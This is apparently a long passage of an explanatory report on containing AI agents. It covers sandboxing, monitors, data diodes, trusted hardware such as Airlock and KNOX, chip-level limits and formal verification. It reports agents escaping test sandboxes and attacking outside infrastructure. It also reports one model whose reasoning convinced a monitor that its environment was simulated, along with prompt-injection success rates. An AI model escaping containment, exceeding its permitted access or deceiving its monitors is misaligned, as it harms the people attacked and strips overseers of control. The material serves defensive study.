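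AISI no longer grants internet access by default and now requires a reason for it. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges, along with checks that each task can be solved within its scope. Anthropic has strengthened its own environments and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Newer models may behave somewhat better. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is still often enough that operators need an effective sandbox.

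### What reduced safeguards imply for ordinary use

All three organisations had turned off some of the safeguards on their own products, or on the products they were testing, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's agents, for instance, ran without its cyber classifiers, product instructions or auto-review. OpenAI and Anthropic have since checked whether safeguards would have made a difference.

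| Safeguard | What the company found afterwards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's product harness and instructions | Attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could fall below 1% of their previous rate in a new test |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| OpenAI's current reasoning monitor | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |
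| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic reported in July |
| Claude Code's judge | Would have blocked two of those three |
| Anthropic's new live monitors | Catch the behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic's new monitors that read reasoning afterwards | Miss the Mythos 5 incident and catch the others |

These results are good news for ordinary users, who get most of the product safeguards and rarely ask an agent to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has no clear indication of it outside testing. But Anthropic and OpenAI ran these checks after they knew what to look for. OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess its safeguards. The monitor's failure to catch Mythos 5 is worrying regardless of who ran the test, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor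 that the environment was simulated.

Nearly all the safeguards in the table are learned classifiers or instructions, so they have the weaknesses of judges and training. They make an agent less likely to test its sandbox, and may detect it when it does, but they don't make the sandbox stronger. When the three organisations turned these safeguards off, they unintentionally tested whether isolation would hold with little else restraining a determined agent, and at OpenAI it did not.

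The restriction to cybersecurity tests is only partly reassuring too. OpenAI's trouble began in May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed. The agent was in a training run, without the product safeguards, but its task was ordinary office work. Ordinary users' sandboxes may also be weaker than the ones that failed. OpenAI's agents had to get past a container, a virtual machine or a network control, while a developer's own agent may run in a plain container with an open internet connection.

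## What do hardware limits add?

OpenAI's agents got out through flawed software, and Anthropic's got out through a connection that should not have existed. Hardware can remove some of these weak points. If a machine has no network cable, its code has no wired connection to use. A suitable processor can also block an agent's access to the program that checks it, even after the agent has taken over its own operating system.

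### No connection, or a connection one way

A machine behind an air gap has no network link to the outside. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes the theory that an attacker who can't communicate with a device can't hack it. The same reasoning applies to an agent, because code on an air-gapped machine can't break into a company over the internet, however capable the model is. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security specialists who now want air gaps for tests of the most capable models.

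An air gap also rules out most of what people want agents for. Ray's assistant couldn't fetch an email or pay an invoice from behind one. If its model ran on another company's servers, it couldn't work at all, since every turn of the loop calls the model. People carry data across air gaps on USB drives, but Story and den Besten consider this cumbersome and insecure.

A data diode is a network device that can physically carry data in only one direction. Story and den Besten built one for about $70 from fibre-optic parts and covered the receiving side's transmit port with tape. Some commercial products cost over $100,000. An operator can also set a firewall to pass traffic one way, but unlike a diode's direction, that setting depends on software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the software can change it.

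A diode's guarantee depends on which way it points. If data can only enter the agent's machine, nothing can leave through the link, even if an attacker controls the machine completely. If data can only leave, nobody outside can use the link to plant instructions or alter files. Nuclear power plants and agencies that handle classified information are the main users of diodes.

An inward diode contains an agent better than an outward one, which still lets the agent send secrets out. OpenAI could have used inward diodes to supply its sandboxes with software. The agents would then have had no route to Hugging Face, but they also couldn't have requested a package.

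A diode rules out any work that needs a reply over the link. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial security, diodes need extra programs at each end to handle ordinary two-way internet protocols, and they can't provide remote access. The receiver also can't request that lost data be sent again. When Story and den Besten sent files through their diode with netcat, a common transfer program, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded, although they found reliable settings for two other programs.

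The assistant needs the bank's reference number to finish its confirmation email, and better software can't remove that need. Air gaps and diodes therefore suit agents that work on a fixed body of material and produce a result for someone to collect. The result still needs checking, because it is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense and may carry information it shouldn't.

### How a machine can prove what it loaded

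If an agent needs replies, its link must be two-way and have a check that keeps working even if the agent takes over the machine. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor whose memory and state the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, cannot read or change.

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, compare six versions of this technology. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where large models usually run. In every version, the protection stops at the boundary, so an outside tool or storage service that the agent uses may have none.

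Someone on another computer can't tell by looking whether a protected environment is genuine or what is running in it. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence of both. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a typical procedure:

1. When a program loads, the platform computes a measurement *m*, which is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the program.
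2. The program runs on an input *x* and produces an output *r*. It computes a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and requests a signed statement containing *m* and *d*.
3. The platform signs the statement with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for that key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, compares *m* with the measurement of the program it expected, and recomputes *d* from the input and output it has.

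The verifier could be a user, a regulator or a service deciding whether to release a password. It doesn't need access to the machine, but it has to trust whoever issued the certificate and know which measurement to expect. It also has to make sure that nobody is reusing an old statement, for example by having the platform include a new random number in each one.

A matching measurement shows which software the machine loaded, but that software may still be faulty. If an operator loads a gate with the self-contradictory spending cap from earlier, the measurement will match even though the gate never blocks anything. Attestation also can't show that a program is still behaving as it did when it loaded, because an attacker may later exploit a flaw in it without changing the measurement. Similarly, a hash of a model's weights can establish which model is running, but nobody can predict from the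 hash what the model will do.

### Airlock: the enforcer in a separate protected machine

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock in response to incidents like OpenAI's. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and the enforcer, which runs the rule checks, in another. Both are confidential virtual machines that use a protection scheme from the chip designer Arm. The enforcer is based on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents. OpenShell normally relies on the host machine's software to separate the agent from the enforcer, whereas Airlock relies on the processor and its firmware.

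Suppose Ray's assistant runs in Airlock and tries to contact the bank. Its request goes into a block of memory that only the two virtual machines can access. The enforcer checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy. If the policy permits the request, the enforcer opens the connection itself. The assistant has only a fake password, which the enforcer replaces with the real one as the request goes out.

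File access works similarly. The enforcer's virtual machine controls the disk and checks each request it receives against a list of folders the agent may read or change. Firmware beneath both virtual machines lets the agent's machine share memory only with the enforcer, so these two routes are meant to be the only ones.

The enforcer also logs network connections and file operations, and copies the records to a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the service has stored its record, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine. File operations don't wait, and the enforcer sends their records about every two seconds.

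Abdollahi and colleagues assume an unusually severe threat model in which the agent controls its own operating system, and the host's operating system and hypervisor may be malicious and may collude with the agent. They trust the processor, its firmware, everything in the enforcer's virtual machine and the user who chooses the policy.

Airlock's guarantees exclude physical attacks and flaws in the processor or firmware. They also exclude denial of service, since the host can always stop running either virtual machine. Wrong answers from the agent and misuse of permitted services are excluded too, and misuse is probably the most important exclusion in practice. Airlock's network policy covers destinations and types of request. If the assistant may use the bank's service, Airlock alone won't stop it from sending 900 to a stranger. An operator can cover this case by adding an engine that checks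 tool calls, such as Progent. Airlock would also have let OpenAI's agents reach the flawed package server if the policy had listed that server as permitted.

### When the agent or the enforcer is compromised

An agent that takes over its own operating system can switch off every check inside its virtual machine and forge requests to the enforcer. This barely expands what it can do on the network, because the enforcer already treats every request as untrusted. The agent can still reach only permitted destinations, and it can't get the real passwords or alter the logs.

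An agent that controls its machine's kernel may be able to weaken the file limits somewhat. The policy engine applies different rules to different users of that machine, and it relies on the kernel to identify the user making each request. The agent could presumably pose as an administrative process and gain whatever extra access such processes have. It still couldn't reach files outside the folder that the enforcer shares with the agent's machine.

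An attacker who compromises the enforcer controls the policy, the real passwords and the network connection, and can write false log entries from then on. Only the records already stored outside the machine are safe. The attacker may be able to erase the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups. Investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened before the takeover, but the records wouldn't stop the agent.

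Security then depends on how hard the enforcer is to break. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system, and the enforcer's virtual machine also runs a full Linux kernel. That is far too much code to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a reference monitor completely. But the agent can reach the enforcer only through the two routes for network traffic and files, so it has fewer places to attack than a program in an ordinary container does.

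### What Airlock costs

| Measurement | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Socket throughput, the rate at which programs exchange data | 51–70% lower |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% slower |
| Most file reads and writes | at most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must each reach the disk before the next | 35% lower throughput |
| Complete agent tasks | 7% longer |
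| Complete agent tasks, with records copied outside | 11% longer |

The socket figures compare Airlock with a demanding baseline, two programs communicating inside one virtual machine. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, is more than the test machine's 2.5-gigabit network port could carry. The 7% delay in completing tasks is small mainly because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. That figure comes from 12 tasks with six runs each, and the agent took different numbers of steps in different runs, so some of the delay may be chance.

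No commercial processor with Arm's protection scheme was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the scheme in software. They expect the overhead to be lower on real hardware. They used a separate simulator to check that the parts work together, but their case for Airlock's security rests on analysis of the design rather than on tests in which agents tried to break out. Moving Airlock to AMD's or Intel's processors would require those companies' cooperation.

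Another option is to put the enforcer on a physically separate processor. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a data processing unit, which handles network traffic and storage for the main processor, and note that NVIDIA is promoting a design of this kind called Sentry. NVIDIA describes its BlueField-4 processors as part of every compute and storage system in its Vera Rubin platform. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*, reports that NVIDIA's hardware and software can quarantine an agent in milliseconds. That could cut short an attack lasting days, such as the one on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't reverse a bank transfer that had already gone through.

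### Who else protected hardware can protect

Airlock protects a user from the user's own agent. Other designs use similar hardware against different parties.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for firms that run agents on someone else's servers. A cloud operator can normally read the memory of the machines it hosts, including customers' documents and prompts. To prevent this, Omega runs the agents in a confidential virtual machine and the model in a protected graphics processor. A confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server, so Omega puts many agents in the same one. The processor confines the agents to a low privilege level, and the program that enforces the policy runs at a higher level, where they can't alter it.

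Omega measures each outside component, such as a model or a tool, before trusting it. It then assumes the component behaves as measured and doesn't defend against a later compromise. Airlock assumes the agent's side is already compromised, so it suits an agent that may act against its operator better than Omega does.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is designed to give regulators reliable records of what an AI agent did in a trial while keeping the company's model weights secret. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of AI systems before release. KNOX runs the agent and a monitor inside protected hardware. A planning model first lists the expected tool calls, and the monitor allows a call only if it exactly matches the next one on the list. A judge checks disclosures against privacy law, which might let a hospital send lab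 results to an insurer but not to a marketing firm. Several regulators can then verify the signed record independently. Producing this evidence added less than 1% to the running time.

Exact matching would be awkward in everyday use. KNOX's planner couldn't list the payment to the cleaning firm in advance, because the amount is in an email it hasn't read. This matters less in a trial, where a blocked call is useful evidence. A more serious weakness is that the hardware's signed report doesn't directly confirm that each task's system-call limits were switched on. Duddu and colleagues suggest measuring those limits too.

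Proof-of-Guardrail is for people who use an agent run by a stranger, such as a bot on a messaging service. The developer may claim that a safety filter checks every answer, but users can't verify this. Jin and colleagues load a public filter into a protected environment, where the platform measures it, and then add the developer's private agent. Users can request a signed statement that the filter ran before an answer was sent. In simulated attacks, verification detected every altered filter, statement and answer. The system increased response times by 34% on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

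The proof shows only that the filter ran. In one experiment, the filter was Llama Guard 3, which caught 54% of unsafe content. The other 46% could have come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the system as proof of safety.

| System | What it protects | From whom |
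|---|---|---|
| Airlock | files, networks, passwords and logs | the agent and the host machine |
| Omega | agents' data, prompts and models | the cloud operator, other customers and other agents |
| KNOX | records of the agent's behaviour, and the model's weights | the server's operator, planted instructions, and regulators who might copy the weights |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | the user's assurance that a filter ran | a developer who skips or alters the filter |

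Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on protected hardware of this kind, and Airlock, Omega and KNOX all exclude such attacks from their threat models. An agent in a data centre can't open the server's case, so physical attacks matter most when the machine must be protected from someone with physical access to it. Covert channels of the kind Lampson described also remain possible.

If Ray's assistant passes a job to another company's agent, the user needs evidence about both environments and the link between them. Forough and colleagues list attestation for such chains of agents as an open problem, and they found no established framework that protects an agent system from end to end.

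### Limits built into AI chips

The designs so far need an operator who wants to install them. Some researchers want AI chips to enforce limits even when their owners object. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a security system for this purpose in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer would seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count calculations, limit the size of a training dataset or require a valid licence. It could also prove to outsiders, without revealing private data, that the chip had stayed within agreed limits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, including the sealed enclosure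 and encrypted links between chips. The enclosure is essential because the owner has physical access to the chip and may be the person the limits are meant to restrain.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats the sealed module as a concept and recommends working on two simpler mechanisms at the same time. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working when its licence runs out, and the owner has to get a new one. Under the fixed-set approach, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a specific group of chips, which makes it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret.

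These mechanisms rely on things that hardware can measure or check directly, such as the number of calculations, the identity of neighbouring chips and the validity of a licence. They are well suited to controlling where a model runs and how much computing it uses, but individual actions are much harder to control from inside the chip. When Ray's assistant requests a transfer, the chip performs multiplications that produce the text of a tool call. The multiplications are of the same kind whether the money is for the cleaning firm or the stranger, and the harness that carries out the transfer may be on another machine. The supervisor would need the text of the call, the user's request and a list of approved accounts to tell the two payments apart, and a policy engine is better placed to make that check.

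Chip limits could still restrict agents indirectly. Refusing to renew a chip's licence would eventually stop every agent running on it, and requiring a licence might prevent an agent from running copies of itself on stolen hardware. A cap on computing could limit how many agents run at once, which might have weakened the agents' collaboration at OpenAI. In principle, a chip could also block a model from running unless an attested gate handled the model's tool calls. Control over the agent's actions would then be only as reliable as the gate's rules and judges.

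## What does a proof that an agent stays within its limits establish?

A mathematical proof can show what a gate will do in every case the proof's assumptions cover, including cases nobody tested, while attestation can show which gate a machine loaded. Researchers now have proofs about several systems that confine agents, but the proofs cover different things.

Suppose the makers of Ray's assistant announce a proof that it keeps to its daily cap of 1,000 per recipient. They might mean any of three claims:

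- The policy engine implements its rules, so it returns "deny" whenever a payment would take the total above 1,000.
- Every payment goes through the engine.
- The rules prevent the harm, so no supplier receives more than 1,000 in a day.

None of these implies the others. The assistant's file-tidying program could bypass the engine even if the engine had no flaws. A supplier with three accounts could still get 3,000 if the policy counts each account separately.

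### A harness proved safe for any model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove a result about PocketFlow, a deliberately small harness. Their proof represents the AI model as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action the harness accepts. Whatever action the procedure returns, the harness must produce only effects that the policy permits.

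The proof compares a detailed model of the harness with an abstract machine that obeys the policy at every step. It shows that the two start in matching states, that each step of the harness matches a step of the abstract machine for the same action, and that matching steps preserve obedience to the policy. By induction, the harness obeys the policy throughout any run. Like Ray's theorem about gates, the proof does not depend on how the AI model chooses its actions.

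The proof covers a modest policy, under which the agent may read files only inside one folder, call only listed tools and take only a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. An open network connection or a flaw in the operating system would make that assumption false. If one of the listed tools runs arbitrary commands, the proof guarantees almost nothing.

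Moon and Varshney name three ways a verified harness could still fail, which correspond closely to the three claims about the daily cap. Dafny would report a failed proof, but it can't detect an effect that bypasses the harness or a policy that omits something the operator cares about.

### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Amazon's agent gateway uses a policy language called Cedar. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar's policy engine in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof, and proved properties of that model. The proofs apply only indirectly to the engine that customers use, which is a separate program written in Rust, a language with more developers and better libraries. To check that the engine matches the model, the engineers run both on many random inputs and look for differences.

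The proofs therefore cover the model, and the evidence about the production engine comes from testing. Testing could miss a rare difference between the two, but this is still much stronger evidence than most software has. The engineers also improved the design by fixing four bugs they found while modelling Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes, and proving it sound.

Cedar's designers also made it possible to translate policies exactly into logical formulas. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, gives the example of someone who reorganises policies and wants to confirm that the permissions haven't changed. An analysis tool can check this for every possible request. It can't determine whether either version is what the organisation wanted, and a verified engine would correctly apply a mistaken rule like the one in AWS's refund example.

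### Tether: proofs about a whole policy

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Tether* by proving what a particular policy achieves over a whole run. Tether is a monitor from Google for agents that run operating-system commands. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the system calls and holds any network request at a proxy. It then translates what happened into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the request. Otherwise it discards both.

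In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report and then tries the same upload command again. Tether allows only the first upload, because copying the inventory transferred a "sensitive" label to the report.

Some of the Lean proofs are about the engine. They show, for instance, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. Other proofs are about the 24-rule policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests, and show that seven invariants hold for every permitted sequence of abstract actions, however long. One invariant is that secret data never reaches an outside machine, which an operator would struggle to establish by reading the 24 rules one at a time.

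All of these proofs are about abstract actions, so they depend on the translation from system calls. If the translation misses one way of copying a file, the engine will apply its rules correctly to an incomplete record. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but have not proved it correct. They used randomly generated workflows and an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor. In the first of three versions, 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded, partly because Tether missed hard links, which are extra names for the same file. In the last version none succeeded, though the test had only ten tasks. The trusted computing base also includes the host's kernel, the tracing software, the proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

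On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's judge blocked 92% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the judge also had Tether's policy, it blocked 89% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

These figures make Tether look somewhat better than it is. They include only runs whose actions it can model, and Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar work. A proof about labels and destinations also doesn't cover judgments about content, such as whether a file the agent is allowed to edit contains malicious code. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other need a model to make such judgments.

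### seL4: a verified kernel

In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behave as its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access rights, so a program can't change memory it has no right to change.

This kind of proof supports the claim that every action reaches the engine. Cedar's proofs don't establish that claim, and Moon and Varshney assume it. An operator could run the agent and the gate as separate programs on seL4 and give the agent only the right to send messages to the gate. To reach anything else, the agent would then need a flaw that the proof doesn't cover. Airlock's enforcer, by contrast, relies on an unverified Linux kernel.

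A proof that an agent stays within its limits doesn't prevent the operator from giving the agent too many rights, and the proof assumes that the hardware works as documented. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

| System | Does the engine implement its rules? | Does every action reach it? | Do the rules prevent the harm? |
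|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow | proved for a model of the harness | assumed | proved only for folder, tool and step limits |
| Cedar | proved for a model, tested for the real code | not covered | tools compare policies with one another |
| Tether | proved | translation tested, tracing trusted | seven invariants proved for one policy |
| seL4 | proved for the kernel's C code | proved for access rights, if the hardware works | depends on the rights the operator grants |

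### Shields and backup controllers

On a physical machine, a limit can be enforced right before the motor or the brake, so there are fewer ways to bypass it. But the rules are about speeds, distances and temperatures, so a proof also requires a model of how the machine and its surroundings respond.

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) developed shields for controllers that learn by trial and error. A shield is a gate that permits only actions a model of the environment shows to be safe. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model, and an algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any response the model allows. The algorithm finds *W*, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. If *δ*(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that might follow when the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, the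 shield permits *a* only if

*δ*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*.

Every state in *W* has at least one action that passes this test, so the shield always has a safe action available. It can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. If a water tank's valve has to stay in each position for a few seconds, the shield must start blocking the valve from opening well before the tank is full.

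Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a high-performing complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A switch monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one can't recover. Nobody has to verify the complex controller, which could be a neural network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a variant, black-box Simplex, that looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the simple controller could still recover from there.

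A backup controller is necessary where stopping is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which nobody can safely switch off while it is moving. Ray's assistant usually doesn't need a backup controller because it can just do nothing.

### A correct proof on an icy road

Suppose a shield has to keep a car from hitting a stationary obstacle. If the car travels at speed *v*, the brakes act after a delay *t*, and they then slow the car at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

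*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 20 m/s with a half-second delay, the car covers 10 m before the brakes act. If they slow it at 7 m/s², it needs another 29 m to stop, for a total of about 39 m. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the total is 110 m.

A shield designed for braking at 7 m/s² lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 39 m away. On ice, the car would be travelling at about 17 m/s when it hit the obstacle. The proof is still correct, because it establishes only that the car stops in time if the brakes give at least 7 m/s², which they don't on ice.

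The designer could instead prove the shield safe for any braking rate of at least 2 m/s². This shield works on both surfaces, but on a dry road with an obstacle 39 m ahead, it allows only about 11.5 m/s, where the original allowed 20 m/s.

Another option is to monitor the road and switch to the stricter limit when the temperature or a slipping wheel suggests ice. The monitor has to detect the ice while the car still has 110 m to stop. If the first sign is that the brakes don't grip at 39 m, no backup controller can prevent the collision. Simplex in general has the same limitation, because the region from which the simple controller can recover is calculated from the same model of the brakes.

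### Interlocks and the Therac-25

A hardware interlock needs a much simpler model, because it tests only one physical condition, such as whether a guard door is closed. It can therefore stop accidents whose cause nobody has identified.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen without independent hardware interlocks. It could fire a very powerful beam that was safe only with the right equipment in its path. The earlier Therac-20 had these interlocks to prevent the beam from firing in the wrong configuration, but the Therac-25's manufacturer left them out and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

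Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation traced the overdoses partly to software flaws. One flaw involved a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a check on the machine's position. Another flaw was also present in the Therac-20's software, where it had blown fuses but injured nobody, because the interlocks had stopped the beam.

Trying to prove that the software always checked the position would have exposed the counter flaw, but someone would have had to think of trying. The interlock did not require anyone to anticipate how the software might fail. However, an interlock that only confirms the equipment is in place will let through a wrong prescription, and a faulty position sensor can defeat it.

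### ConfGuard: checking an agent against physics

An agent that schedules maintenance doesn't move machinery, but a bad decision can still destroy a machine. Arunkumar and colleagues built ConfGuard for such agents, so it checks both the agent's decisions and the estimates behind them, using its physical rule about how a machine's remaining life can change.

The first of its two checks carries a machine's recently accepted estimates forward in time and uses their median as a reference. If a new estimate differs from this reference by more than a set tolerance, a person takes over. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrate the tolerance on whole machine histories, using a method related to the statistical certificates for judges. They prove that on average at most 5% of an unattacked machine's readings will go to a person, provided the machine resembles those in the calibration set. That set needs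 at least 19 histories.

The other check applies to the agent's decision. A fixed rule uses the estimate and its margin of error to choose immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. If the agent requests a different option, ConfGuard rejects the request and lets the agent try once more.

Tests on NASA's simulated jet engines gave these results. In the sensor attacks, the attacker knows ConfGuard's thresholds and tries to stay within them.

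| Attack | Simpler defence | Success against simpler defence | Success against ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered reading makes a healthy engine seem to need urgent maintenance | fixed range of plausible values | 52.9% | 4.6% |
| One altered reading hides an engine's coming failure | fixed range of plausible values | 15.1% | 0% |
| Readings drift gradually until a healthy engine seems to need urgent maintenance | fixed range of plausible values | 100% | 63.8% |
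| Planted text changes the urgency of a request | defensive prompt | 29% | 0% |
| Planted text changes another detail, such as a part number | defensive prompt | 18% | 16% |

The gradual attack works because each accepted reading shifts the reference for the next one. Arunkumar and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can move a single estimate without detection, but an attacker with enough time can take many small steps. When ConfGuard updated its reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the attack's success rate fell to 48%.

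Arunkumar and colleagues warn that the 0% success rate for planted text does not measure ConfGuard's strength. They define a successful attack as one that makes the agent depart from the fixed rule, and ConfGuard rejects every such departure, so the result follows from the definition. It also depends on the sensor readings being accurate. When an attacker falsified the readings with only the decision check running, harmful decisions rose from 54% to 88%, because the check made the agent follow the false estimate. With both checks running, the figure was 12%. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also trigger the first check, which in one test sent 96% of decisions to a person.

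### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee based on three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

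Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. Testers can miss failures, a system may behave differently when it detects a test, and conditions change after release. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. It adds that outsiders can examine and dispute a written specification, which is hard to do with a training process.

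They don't expect one method to suit every problem. Some safety rules need no world model because they hold in every possible world. Ray's daily cap, for example, concerns only what the gate lets through. A world model is necessary when the rule is about consequences, such as "never take an action that injures someone".

### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Critics doubt that such a model is possible for open-ended tasks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the world is not such a system. For example, engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

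Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are the hardest to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

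Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a specification proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. This bound can become weak over many steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Calculating it also requires knowing *ε*, which is hard to estimate for conditions nobody has encountered.

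They also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument seems weaker because a dangerous system only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof needs one that covers everything the system might do.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more convincingly that a model can be useful without being exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. The shield designed for any braking rate of at least 2 m/s² uses such a model. The shield's guarantee holds on any road surface that allows at least that rate, even though the model doesn't predict the surface.

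The disagreement is then about whether a model can be cautious enough to be sound and still permit useful work. A cautious model of brakes reduces speed somewhat, but a cautious model of people may rule out nearly all useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for each one. If Ray's assistant emails a supplier, some of the supplier's possible responses are harmful, so a verifier with a broad specification might have to refuse every email. The operator would then have to use narrower rules about recipients and contents.

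Narrow guarantees may still be valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This guarantee requires a list of sequences but no simulation of the human body. Dickson's objection applies much more strongly to another of their proposals, an AI system that would verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set bound.

Recent work has not settled how to build world models adequate for such proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but says models with formal guarantees remain hard to build. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says formal verification scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that an adequate model must cover the social and mental worlds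 as well as the physical one.

Researchers have made some progress with models that AI systems learn from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the environment it represents, and a sound proof needs this kind of figure. However, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates.

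### When AI writes the proofs

Progress on the verifier has been much faster. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. By 2026, AI models had written the proofs for both Tether and PocketFlow. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines.

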